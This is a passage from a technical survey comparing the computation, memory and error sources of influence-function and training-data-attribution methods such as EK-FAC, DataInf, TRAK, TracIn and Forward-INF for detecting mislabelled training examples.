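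More computation does not remove this error, whereas LiSSA approaches the right answer if it runs long enough with suitable settings. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines EK-FAC and LiSSA in an algorithm called ASTRA. It uses the EK-FAC inverse to even out the curvature, so that a LiSSA-style recursion needs hundreds of steps instead of the thousands it might otherwise need. With suitable settings, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer and later steps refine it. On a convolutional network, EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the effects of retraining on random subsets, while ASTRA scores averaged over several models reached 0.6. Part of that gain may come from the averaging.

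EK-FAC remains in regular use. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adopted it in place of a diagonal approximation. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) uses it for models that combine images and text, estimating the curvature once and reusing it for every pair of training and test examples.

### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid both eigendecompositions and iteration. They replace the Hessian of each layer with G, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples, and then exchange the order of averaging and inversion:

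(average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ average of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each matrix on the right is a multiple of the identity plus the product of one vector with itself. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a matrix directly:

(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ))

Multiplying by the summed reference gradient u and averaging gives the vector s that approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product:

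s = (1/λ) (u − average of [gᵢᵀu / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ)] gᵢ)

For n examples this takes n inner products gᵢᵀu, n inner products gᵢᵀgᵢ and n scaled additions. Scoring takes another n inner products, sᵀgᵢ. The total is about 4np multiplications, and the program never builds a p-by-p matrix.

Kwon and colleagues write the score in a different form, which contains the inner product of every training gradient with every other one. Computing it as written takes n² inner products. For 50,000 examples and the 51,200 last-layer parameters of a hundred-class network, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, compared with 10¹⁰ if s is computed first. The scores are the same, but computing s first requires the sum to be complete before scoring starts, so the program has to either store all n gradients or compute them twice. The O(p) memory that Kwon and colleagues report applies when the gradients are computed twice.

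The DataInf paper also lists LiSSA at O(np²) operations and O(p²) memory, which makes DataInf look better by a factor of p. According to a footnote, LiSSA can reach the same order as DataInf without forming the matrix, and the experiments use this faster version. DataInf's real advantage is that it needs no iterations or step size.

The exchange is accurate if the damping is large compared with the squared lengths of the gradients, or if the gradients are nearly identical up to sign. Otherwise it can fail badly. Suppose half the gradients are (3, 0) and half are (0, 1), so that G is diagonal with entries 4.5 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the exact inverse gives the second direction 7.7 times the weight of the first. DataInf gives it 1.08 times the weight, which is almost the same as leaving the Hessian out. With λ = 100, both give a ratio of 1.04, but only because damping that strong removes almost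 all the effect of curvature.

This happens because DataInf's averaging weakens the curvature correction. Compared with a multiple of the identity, the exact inverse with damping λ shrinks a direction of curvature c by the fraction c/(c + λ). The sum of these fractions over all directions, called the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which curvature exceeds the damping. In DataInf, each example shrinks only its own gradient direction, by a fraction below 1, so the average of the n corrections also totals less than 1, however many parameters the layer has. If the effective dimension is in the hundreds, DataInf can reproduce only a small part of the correction.

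Kwon and colleagues prove that DataInf has an error bound that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend DataInf for LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its large weight matrices and training two thin matrices alongside each one. The small inner dimension these two share is called the rank. To test DataInf, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on four text-classification datasets with 20% of the labels flipped, and compared each method with the exact formula for G. DataInf had the highest correlation at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and its correlation generally fell as the rank rose. LiSSA ran for only 10 iterations, far fewer than it usually needs.

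Those correlations don't measure the error from using G in place of the Hessian. The average of gᵢgᵢᵀ matches the Hessian in expectation when labels are drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, but DataInf uses the training labels. A wrong label with a large gradient adds to the apparent curvature in the direction of that gradient, which reduces its score. In the two-parameter example, replacing the Hessian with G raises the runner-up's score from 13% to 58% of the wrong label's, which is worse than the 50% with the identity. With the damping that Kwon and colleagues recommend, a tenth of the mean squared gradient entry, DataInf's exchange of averaging and inversion lowers this to 32%. The two errors partly cancel here, but there is no reason to expect this in general.

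### Arnoldi iteration

Another approach is to keep the Hessian's few largest eigenvalues and ignore the rest. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, find them with Arnoldi iteration, a standard method of numerical linear algebra:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian of a batch of examples.
3. Subtract the components that lie along the earlier vectors, rescale the remainder to length 1 and return to step 2.
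4. After J rounds, compute the eigenvectors of the small J-by-J table that describes how the Hessian acts on these vectors. Convert the d with the largest eigenvalues, in absolute value, into directions in parameter space.

Repeated multiplication amplifies the directions of strong curvature, so the leading eigenvectors emerge first. The Hessian-vector products take O(Jbp) operations and the subtractions take O(J²p). Memory is the tighter limit, because the program has to keep all J vectors. Schioppa and colleagues used up to 200 rounds. For ResNet-34, that would mean storing 200 vectors of 84 megabytes each, or about 17 gigabytes.

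In these d directions the Hessian is diagonal, so inverting it means dividing by the d corresponding eigenvalues. Schioppa and colleagues project each example's gradient onto the d directions with directional derivatives, so they never store a full gradient. This projection takes O(dp) operations per example and suits comparing many test examples with many training examples. Finding wrong labels with one summed reference gradient u requires less computation. Projecting u, dividing by the eigenvalues and converting the result back into parameter space takes O(dp) operations once and gives a single vector s that serves for every example.

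The error comes from everything outside the d directions, including the flattest ones, which the true inverse amplifies most. Schioppa and colleagues give two reasons for dropping these directions. First, they show that the quadratic function behind the influence formula changes by at most half the first omitted eigenvalue times the squared length of the displacement. This bound is weaker than it looks, because the displacement can be very long in flat directions. Second, they show that noise in the Hessian causes errors whose variance grows as 1/c² in a direction of curvature c, so estimates along flat directions are unreliable.

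In the two-parameter example, keeping only the direction with curvature 5 leaves s = (−0.24, 0). The wrong label still ranks first with a score of 0.264, but the correctly labelled examples at x = −3 score 0.216, or 82% as much. The discarded flat direction carried most of the useful information here. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* restricted the solution to subspaces with different levels of curvature in real networks, and similarly found that the low-curvature components were essential for predicting the effects of retraining. This is fairly strong evidence against using truncation to estimate influence accurately, though detecting wrong labels requires only a good ranking.

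### HyperINF

*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) inverts a matrix A with Schulz's iteration, which starts from a rough guess X and repeatedly replaces it with X(2I − AX). Each step squares the error I − AX, so the error shrinks quickly if it is small enough at the start. If A is the number 5 and the first guess is 0.1, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.06, 0.004 and then 0.00002.

Schulz's iteration converges much faster than LiSSA. Zhou and colleagues start from 0.0005 times the identity and use damping of 0.01. In a direction with no curvature beyond the damping, the error starts at 0.999995, and repeated squaring brings it below 1% in 20 steps. LiSSA with a step size of 0.0005 would need about 900,000 steps. But each Schulz step multiplies whole N-by-N matrices, which takes O(N³) operations, so J steps take O(JN³). Ordinary inversion takes only O(N³). The main advantage of Schulz's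 iteration is practical, because graphics processors are very good at multiplying matrices.

Zhou and colleagues reduce computation by using a smaller curvature matrix. For a LoRA matrix with N rows and r columns, the flattened gradient has p = Nr entries, so the usual curvature matrix is p by p. They instead keep the gradient as an N-by-r matrix g and average ggᵀ, which is only N by N. With r = 16, this takes 1/256 of the memory. The replacement is valid if the r columns of the gradient are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. LoRA training doesn't guarantee this, and more Schulz steps don't correct the error if the assumption fails. In EK-FAC terms, the replacement sets one of the two Kronecker factors to a multiple of the identity.

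Zhou and colleagues count O(N³) operations per matrix for the inverse, but they omit the nN²r operations needed to form the average of ggᵀ. With 50,000 examples, N = 1,024 and r = 16, forming the average takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations, about 20 times as many as 20 Schulz steps. Their comparison also lists O(p²) operations for applying DataInf's inverse, which is correct only if the program builds the matrix first.

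They tested the inversion on random matrices with 512 to 4,096 rows, built from 200 to 12,800 random vectors. Schulz's iteration reached a low error within 20 steps, while the errors of DataInf and LiSSA grew with the size of the matrix. The dilution described above explains DataInf's failure. With 512 rows and 12,800 vectors, the exact inverse multiplies most directions by roughly 1, but DataInf multiplies them by nearly 100.

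The LiSSA result is less informative because the recursion that Zhou and colleagues print has no step size, so it diverges whenever an eigenvalue exceeds 2. For 512 rows, random-matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 6.8 with 200 vectors and about 1.4 with 12,800. This probably explains why LiSSA converged in their test only with many vectors. A suitable step size would have prevented the divergence.

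### TRAK and LoGra

The last group of methods shrinks the gradients without changing the form of the curvature. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it from p numbers to d. Inverting a d-by-d matrix takes d³ operations, about 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 4,096, which is trivial.

TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. For each example it takes the gradient of the log-odds that the network assigns to the given label, projects it to d dimensions, and stacks the results in an n-by-d table Φ. The score of training example i for a test example with projected gradient φ is

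φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − the probability of example i's label)

The final factor is large for labels to which the model assigns low probability. Because this factor is not part of ΦᵀΦ, wrong labels don't inflate the curvature as they do in DataInf. Park and colleagues average the scores over k models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effect of randomness in training. This multiplies all the costs by k. It also adds k training runs, unless the user substitutes checkpoints from a single run.

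Projecting n gradients of length p with a dense random matrix takes npd operations. For the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, 50,000 examples and d = 4,096, this is 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 3,000 times as many as the inversion and far more than EK-FAC needs in total. Forming ΦᵀΦ takes another nd², or 8 × 10¹¹. The random matrix would take up 16 gigabytes for this layer. Park and colleagues wrote a GPU program that avoids storing it, but this doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

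*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra for language models. LoGra reduces both the computation and the memory needed for projection by using the same structure as EK-FAC. A linear layer's gradient is δaᵀ, so LoGra can project a and δ separately to √d numbers each, then take their outer product. If a and δ have 1,000 elements each and d = 4,096, each vector shrinks to 64 elements. This takes about 130,000 multiplications per example instead of 4 billion, without forming the full gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues calculate that the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to 1 gigabyte. Sindlinger and colleagues use a similar two-sided projection for a model with about 10⁸ parameters, but apply it to each layer's gradient matrix.

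With the projection this fast, forming the d-by-d curvature matrix is the largest remaining computation in the example. A program could estimate the matrix from a sample of the data. It also has to store n projected gradients, which take up 0.8 gigabytes per layer here.

Saving the training gradients helps when new test examples keep arriving, because the program can read the stored gradients instead of recomputing them. Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC on an 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who scores a training set once against one reference set benefits much less from saving gradients.

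Projection may take more space than storing the gradient exactly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *dattri-LLM* that the vectors a and δ represent a gradient exactly. For an example with T positions, such as the words of a text, these vectors take T(N_i + N_o) numbers instead of N_iN_o. In the last layer of an ordinary image classifier, T is 1, so the 10-gigabyte table of gradients for CIFAR-100N shrinks to 50,000 rows of 612 numbers, or about 120 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy. For the 1,000-by-1,000 layer with T = 1, the exact vectors take about half the space of a projection to 4,096 dimensions. Projection saves memory when T is large, as it is for long texts and for convolutional layers, which have many image positions.

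The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual justification for random projection, guarantees that a modest d approximately preserves the inner products between a fixed set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that this isn't enough for influence scores, because projection also changes the matrix that the program inverts. Without damping, a guarantee on the relative error can hold for all pairs of gradients only if d is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a network with more parameters than examples, that rank is typically about n, so a guarantee for 50,000 images would need about 50,000 dimensions. TRAK's formula has no damping and its users choose a much smaller d, so this guarantee can't explain its good results in practice.

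With damping, d only has to grow with the effective dimension divided by ε², where ε is the allowed error. The effective dimension can't exceed the trace of the matrix divided by λ, which is about 2,900 for ResNet-18 with λ = 5. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on three small models with 5,000 training examples each, a d of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to get close to the best attainable prediction of retraining effects. Stronger damping lowers the required d, but intermediate damping usually gave the best predictions. Hu and colleagues suggest first choosing λ on a validation set, using a large d, and then finding the smallest d that works with that λ.

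Projection also introduces error when the gradient of a reference example has components that no training gradient shares. These components don't affect the exact score, but they do affect the projected one, and the resulting error shrinks only as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions kept. LoGra's two-sided projection needs a larger d for the same guarantee, because each side has to be accurate by itself. The required d grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving the error ε takes 16 times as many dimensions instead of 4 times as many. LoGra's projection takes so little compute that this can still be worthwhile, but the larger d also increases the nd² and d³ terms.

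### The costs side by side

The table gives the costs for one layer or LoRA matrix and one summed reference gradient. It omits constant factors and the passes that compute the gradients. For HyperINF, N is the number of rows in the LoRA matrix. The TRAK entries are for one model, and the LoGra entries assume a square layer with one position per example.

| Method | Preparation | Scoring one example | Memory | Main source of error |
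|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | n(N_i² + N_o² + p) + N_i³ + N_o³ + p(N_i + N_o) | p | N_i² + N_o² + p | Separate averages for inputs and output gradients; no curvature between layers |
| DataInf | np | p | p, or np with stored gradients | Exchange of averaging and inversion; training labels in the curvature |
| Arnoldi iteration | Jbp + J²p + Jdp | p, or dp with separate projections | Jp | Loss of all but d directions |
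| HyperINF | nNp + JN³ | p | N² + p | Assumption that gradient columns are independent and alike |
| TRAK | npd + nd² + d³ | d | nd + d², plus pd if the program stores the random matrix | d below the rank of the curvature, without damping |
| LoGra | n√(pd) + nd² + d³ | d | nd + d² + √(pd) | d too small for the damping; two-sided projection |

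## Cost by analysis: methods that leave out the Hessian

Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix removes the preparation stage, with its solver, factorisation or projection, so nearly all the remaining computation goes into gradients. The methods below differ in how many gradients they compute, how many versions of the model they use, and whether a forward pass can replace a gradient computation.

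### The inner-product score

The simplest method, which Yang and colleagues call Inner Product, scores example i by −uᵀgᵢ. This score can be interpreted without the influence formula. If an optimiser takes one small step of size η on example i, the parameters move by −ηgᵢ and the reference loss changes by about −ηuᵀgᵢ. A positive score therefore means one more step on the example would raise the reference loss.

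As with the Hessian-based scores, summing the reference gradients before scoring reduces the computation. The sum takes O(vp) operations and scoring takes O(np), for a total of O((n + v)p) instead of O(nvp) for scoring every pair. Chhabra and colleagues list O(nvp) for this score, which they call gradient tracing, and O(np) for their own method. Summing the reference gradients first would remove most of that gap.

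For a fully connected layer, comparing gradients pair by pair takes fewer than nvp multiplications. Each gradient is a product δaᵀ, so the inner product of two gradients is (δ·δ′)(a·a′), which takes N_i + N_o multiplications instead of N_iN_o. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes this shortcut. It can't be used with a summed gradient, because a sum of many such gradients is no longer the product of two vectors. For the last layer of a hundred-class network, the shortcut takes 612 multiplications per pair, while the summed gradient takes 51,200 per training example. Summing therefore takes fewer multiplications when there are more than about 84 reference examples, and a twelfth as many when there are 1,000.

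Computing the last layer's gradient doesn't need a backward pass either. With cross-entropy loss, δ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the given label and 0 elsewhere. A forward pass produces both δ and a.

The reference set has to be separate from the training set. The training gradients sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so using the whole training set as the reference makes u nearly zero. The remainder comes from weight decay and incomplete convergence. Chhabra and colleagues compute their baselines from training data only, which may disadvantage the inner-product score in their comparisons.

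### TracIn

The inner product at the final model describes one hypothetical step, whereas TracIn, a method from Garima and colleagues, adds up the steps that training actually took. The total fall in a reference example's loss is the sum of the changes at each step, and TracIn attributes each change to the training example used in that step. On a small MNIST network, linear estimates of these changes had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes.

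Replaying every step is impractical, so TracIn uses k checkpoints:

influence(i) = − Σ η_c u_cᵀ g_{i,c}, summed over the checkpoints c

Here η_c is the learning rate around checkpoint c, and both gradients are computed from the model at that checkpoint. Garima and colleagues got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally. Unlike the Hessian-based formula, this one doesn't assume that training has converged. It measures how much an example lowered the reference loss during training, which is slightly different from the effect of deleting the example.

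TracIn recomputes the gradients at every checkpoint, so it takes k(n + v) gradients and O(k(n + v)p) operations. For CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues trained for 270 epochs (passes over the data) and used every 30th checkpoint, nine in all. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, computing full gradients at nine checkpoints adds about 3% to the training computation, and computing gradients for only the last layer, as they did, adds about 1%.

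Nine checkpoints of ResNet-34 take up about 760 megabytes. Storing each example's gradients takes far more, about 92 gigabytes for nine checkpoints and only the last layer of the CIFAR-100N network. Garima and colleagues suggest joining each example's gradients into one long vector and storing it, so that a nearest-neighbour search can answer new queries quickly. Someone looking for wrong labels can avoid this storage by processing one checkpoint at a time, adding the scores to a running total and discarding the gradients.

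The choice of checkpoints matters more than their number. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They avoid the start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the end, when gradients are tiny and the final model alone can give noisy scores. Different checkpoints also reveal different errors. In their CIFAR-10 model, scores from epoch 30 revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and scores from epoch 150 revealed more trucks. Yang and colleagues object that early checkpoints may not reflect an example's influence on the finished model, and that scores with opposite signs cancel when added. The better choice probably depends on how many of the wrong labels the network has memorised. Once it has memorised nearly all of them, their gradients are small and an earlier checkpoint is more informative.

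### Ensembles without saved checkpoints

TracIn is unavailable for many published models because their developers release only the final parameters. Kim, Kim and Yang, in *GEX*, make their own ensemble by training k copies of the final model a little further. Their scoring rule comes from rewriting the influence formula. Suppose d is a random displacement of the parameters, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. The average of (uᵀd)(gᵢᵀd) is then exactly uᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, and each factor is a linear estimate of how much d changes a loss. GEX replaces the random displacements with those produced by further training, and the linear estimates with the actual changes in loss:

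influence(i) = − average over the k copies of (change in reference loss) × (change in example i's loss)

The minus sign matches the convention used here. Scoring requires (k + 1)(n + v) forward passes and about nk multiplications, but no gradients. GEX never forms a Hessian, but curvature can still affect the scores, because additional training tends to move the parameters further in directions where the loss is flat.

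Obtaining the copies may take much more computation than scoring. Kim and colleagues used 32 copies, 800 further steps and, for the original training, batches of 1,024 images. Their pseudocode applies the steps to each copy. If each copy takes 800 steps with the same batch size, the total is about 520 passes over CIFAR-10, more than twice the 200 epochs of the original training. If the copies share the 800 steps, the total is about 16 passes. Their bound multiplies steps, copies and parameters but leaves out the batch size. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation in either case. With four copies instead of 32, the AUC on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels fell only from 0.997 to 0.994.

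Yang and colleagues describe GEX differently, as an average of gradient inner products over the further-trained copies, and give it the same running time as the plain inner product. Kim and colleagues separately tested a similar variant, which used projected gradients, and found that it detected mislabelled examples less well than GEX. The results Yang and colleagues report under the name GEX may therefore not apply to the original method.

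Their own IP Ensemble needs no saved checkpoints or further training. It makes five copies of the final model, uses dropout to set a small random share of each copy's parameters to zero, and averages the inner-product scores. Each copy needs its own set of gradients. Yang and colleagues report 65 seconds for one set on CIFAR-10N, so five sets would take over five minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the inner products.

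| Method | Source of the k models | Computation to obtain them | Computation to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Checkpoints saved during training | None | k(n + v) gradients |
| GEX | J further training steps per copy | kJb gradients | (k + 1)(n + v) forward passes |
| IP Ensemble | Dropout on the final parameters | Almost none | k(n + v) gradients |

Larger dropout ensembles don't seem worthwhile. Going from five copies to 20 quadruples the gradient computation, but in Yang and colleagues' tests on four label sets, it changed the accuracy after retraining by at most 0.15 points. They also report identical accuracies and standard deviations for dropout rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on all four label sets, which is implausible if dropout at these rates changed the models.

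### The argument from heavy damping

Yang and colleagues justify leaving out the Hessian partly on the grounds that heavy damping makes its inverse behave like a multiple of the identity. A user who needs heavy damping anyway could therefore use the identity from the start.

In the two-parameter example, damping of 5 raises the runner-up's score from 13% to 37% of the mislabelled example's score. Damping of 50 raises it to 48%, close to the 50% reached when the identity matrix replaces the Hessian.

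But the Hessian stops mattering only when λ is much larger than the largest curvature, here 5. In practice, people often use less damping than that. With Klochkov and Liu's settings for ResNet-18, the sharpest direction gets 1/55 of the weight of a flat one, whereas the identity gives both the same weight. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) explain that more damping stabilises the calculation and makes it less sensitive to badly conditioned directions, but biases the result away from the true inverse.

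The damped inverse resembles the identity in most directions, but that does little to justify leaving out the Hessian. Kim and colleagues show why, using the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ in place of the Hessian. This matrix has curvature in at most n directions, and every training gradient lies entirely within them. For ResNet-18 and 50,000 images, these are less than 0.5% of the 11 million directions, and the inverse's behaviour in the rest has no effect on the scores.

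The inner product is therefore a poor approximation to the influence formula at ordinary damping, but it may still detect mislabelled examples well. Yang and colleagues claim only that it reliably indicates whether an example is helpful or harmful, which is often all that data cleaning requires. They expect it to fail on undertrained models, whose reference gradient is still noisy and may not point in a useful direction. An approximate inverse Hessian can also be inaccurate enough to do more harm than using the identity in its place, so the choice between them has to rest on detection experiments.

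### Outlier gradient analysis

The scores above, except for their self-influence versions, need trusted reference examples. Chhabra and colleagues drop this requirement by assuming that most training examples help the model and that the harmful minority have unusual gradients. Their method collects all n gradients, runs an outlier detector on them and removes the most unusual examples, by default 5% of the data.

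They test three detectors. The first two rank the gradients by their L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The squared L2 norm is the self-influence score with the identity in place of the inverse Hessian. Computing the norms from the gradients takes O(np) operations, and sorting them takes O(n log n). For a last layer, the gradient δaᵀ has an L1 or L2 norm equal to the norm of δ times the same norm of a, so 612 numbers per example are enough instead of 51,200.

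The third detector, Isolation Forest, flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest. To build a tree, the program draws a small random sample of examples, picks one gradient entry at random and splits the sample at a random value of that entry. It splits the resulting parts in the same way until each example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual example tends to end up alone after few splits, so a low average number of splits over many trees marks an outlier.

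With s examples per tree, the usual depth limit is log₂ s, so building t trees takes O(ts log s) operations and scoring all the examples takes O(nt log s). Neither cost depends on p. With 100 trees and the common sample size of 256, scoring an example requires reading at most eight entries per tree, or 800 in total. A tree with 256 leaves has at most 255 splits, so the forest can use at most 25,500 of the 51,200 columns. The O(np) bound that Chhabra and colleagues give for their method is the cost of collecting the gradients.

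They shrink the CIFAR-100N gradients first with a sparse random projection, in which most entries of the random matrix are zero. They let a software library choose the number of dimensions. With the library's default tolerance of 10%, this would be about 9,300, which cuts the table from 10 gigabytes to about 1.9. But the projection takes far more operations than any of the detectors:

| Step for 50,000 images and 100 classes | Approximate operations |
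|---|---|
| Forward passes through ResNet-34 | at least 10¹² |
| Sparse projection to 9,300 dimensions | 10¹¹ |
| L1 or L2 norms from the full table | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| L1 or L2 norms from δ and a | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Isolation Forest | 4 × 10⁷ |

The first row counts each of the 21 million weights once per image, which is too low for convolutional layers. Collecting the gradients therefore accounts for most of the computation, and a faster detector would hardly reduce the total. Chhabra and colleagues varied the number of trees from 25 to 200 and found no trend in accuracy after retraining, but using fewer trees also makes little difference to the total. The number of reads is also an imperfect guide to running time. Isolation Forest, which reads scattered entries, took longer than the norms on CIFAR-10N.

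Like self-influence, these detectors distinguish poorly between two examples that contradict each other. In the two-parameter example, both norms rank the wrong label first, but the correct label at the same x scores 82% as high. The assumption that harmful examples are a minority is also harder to justify when 40% of the labels are wrong, as in the noisiest CIFAR-10N set. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how many examples to flag is still an unsolved problem in outlier detection generally.

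### Replacing backward passes with forward passes

If gradients account for most of the computation, the remaining way to reduce it is to compute fewer of them. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) measured the potential saving on ViT-b-32, an image model built from transformer layers. Computing gradients took up to 10.92 times as long and 5.36 times as much memory as a forward pass. By operation count, a forward and a backward pass together should take only about three times as long as a forward pass alone.

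Their method, Forward-INF, exploits a symmetry. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the formula gives the same value for the influence of a training example on the reference set and for the influence of the reference set on that training example. The program can therefore change the model using the reference set and watch the training losses:

1. Starting from the trained model, take J gradient steps on the reference set. By default these go uphill, raising the reference loss.
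2. Compute each training example's loss under the old and the new model, which takes two forward passes.
3. Rank the examples by the difference.

With a single small step, the difference in loss is proportional to uᵀgᵢ, so Forward-INF gives the inner-product ranking without computing any training gradients. Examples whose loss falls as the reference loss rises are suspect. Over several steps, curvature also matters, but it is the curvature of the reference loss. Uphill steps amplify directions of high curvature, whereas an inverse Hessian would shrink them. Ko and colleagues found that uphill and downhill steps worked about equally well, so this effect may be small at their settings.

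Forward-INF takes Jv gradients and 2n forward passes for n training examples, v reference examples and J steps. With 50,000 training examples, 1,000 reference examples and ten steps, this is equivalent to about 209,000 forward passes if a gradient takes 10.92 times as long as a forward pass. The inner-product score with full gradients is equivalent to about 557,000. If a gradient takes only three times as long, Forward-INF's advantage is much smaller, at 130,000 forward passes against 153,000. Forward-INF has no advantage over the inner-product score with last-layer gradients, which needs one forward pass per example where Forward-INF needs two. Forward-INF also requires the user to tune the number and size of the steps.

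The symmetry is exact in the formula but only approximate in real retraining. Ko and colleagues compared the effects of removing training data with those of adding reference data. For logistic regression, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.81 across single CIFAR-10 images. For a convolutional network, the effects of single images were too noisy to measure, so they compared groups of images with different shares of wrong labels and found a correlation of 0.88. These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for label cleaning, which has to rank single examples.

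Ma and Nyarko also use forward passes for scoring, but they do the heavy computation before any query. For each training example, they slightly raise its weight in the training loss, take J gradient steps from the trained model and store the resulting change in the parameters. They then repeat this with the weight slightly lowered. To score the example for a new query, they run the query through both altered models and compare the outputs. With enough steps, the result approaches the influence formula with the damped inverse Hessian, so the method accounts for curvature without inverting the Hessian.

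This suits a company that answers billions of queries and wants to credit a limited number of data sources, but it is poorly suited to finding wrong labels because every training example needs its own simulation. In Ma and Nyarko's tests on an MNIST network with 110,000 parameters, the scores improved quickly up to about 200 steps. With 200 steps for each of 50,000 examples, even a variant that runs only one simulation per example needs 10 million parameter updates. Each update uses the gradient of the training loss, so the number of example gradients is even larger. For ResNet-34, the stored changes would take 4.2 terabytes.

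Because of the symmetry behind Forward-INF, a user could avoid this by changing the weight of the reference set instead, running the simulation once and comparing each training example's loss under the altered models. That would take a few hundred updates in total, followed by two forward passes per training example. It would in effect solve for the inverse-Hessian-vector product as LiSSA does, but with ordinary training steps in place of Hessian-vector products.

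## Cost by analysis: self-influence scores

Self-influence replaces the summed reference gradient u with the example's own gradient, so the score is gᵢᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹gᵢ. This multiplies the computation by thousands for an iterative solver, but reduces it when the identity replaces the inverse Hessian.

### Why wrong labels score high

Self-influence divided by n estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if the example were deleted and the model retrained. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog labelled "cat". Without that image, the model learns from the rest of the data to predict "dog", so the loss on the label "cat" rises. When a correctly labelled dog is deleted, its loss changes much less, because the model can still learn the label from the other dog images.

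In the two-parameter example, deleting the mislabelled point and refitting the line raises the loss on that point by 0.232. The formula predicts an increase of 1.452/8, or 0.182. Deleting one of the correctly labelled points at x = −3 raises its loss by only 0.062.

Omitting the reference set saves only O(vp) operations, which is little when v is much smaller than n. Avoiding the work of obtaining trusted labels saves more.

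Another weakness, which more computation cannot remove, is that correctly labelled examples can also score highly. For the straight-line model, the score equals the squared error times (x²/5 + 1), so it is large for a wrong label but also for an input far from the others. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) lists ambiguous, out-of-distribution and difficult examples as other causes of high self-influence. Jung and colleagues used self-influence to look for correctly labelled images that contradict a misleading pattern, such as a seagull over a desert when most seagulls appear over the sea. Its precision was mostly below 25% at the end of training, but it did better after only five epochs. An early checkpoint, which helps to catch wrong labels before the network memorises them, therefore probably also flags more of the unusual images whose labels are correct.

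### One solve per example

Validation-based influence computes (H + λI)⁻¹u once and reuses it for every training example. Self-influence needs a different vector, (H + λI)⁻¹gᵢ, for each example. Summing the gradients first doesn't help, because gᵢ appears twice in the score. Solving once for the sum of two gradients mixes the two self-influences with the influence of each example on the other, and these terms can't be separated. The symmetry that Ko and colleagues use in Forward-INF doesn't help either, because there is no smaller reference set on which to perform the expensive step.

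For LiSSA, the total computation rises from O((n + v + Jb)p) to O(nJbp). With Klochkov and Liu's settings for ResNet-18, one solve takes 15,000 Hessian-vector products, so 50,000 solves take 750 million. If each product takes as long as 1.7 gradients, that is about 130 times the computation of a 200-epoch training run, but still about 1/400 of the computation needed to retrain the model once per example.

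Published figures for "Self-LiSSA" don't reflect the time that n separate solves would take. Chhabra and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both list the method at O(np), and in their tests on CIFAR-10N it took only 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary LiSSA. Chhabra and colleagues' LiSSA calculation took about 24 seconds, so repeating it for each of 50,000 examples would take two weeks. Both papers' programs must therefore have shared work between examples in some way. Both papers credit the method to Bejan and colleagues, but Bejan and colleagues used Arnoldi iteration, which makes such sharing possible.

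DataInf needs no solver, but it loses its linear cost. Putting the example's own gradient into the formula of Kwon and colleagues gives

self-influence(k) ≈ (1/λ) (gₖᵀgₖ − average over i of [(gᵢᵀgₖ)² / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ)])

The square prevents the program from summing over i first, so a direct evaluation needs the inner product of every pair of training gradients. For 50,000 examples there are 1.25 billion pairs. How much this matters depends on the layers:

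- With full ResNet-34 gradients, the inner products take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, or about 44 minutes at 10¹³ per second. Storing the gradients would take 4.2 terabytes.
- For the last layer of a hundred-class network, each inner product takes 612 multiplications if the program works with δ and a. The total is less than 10¹², or under a tenth of a second at the same speed.

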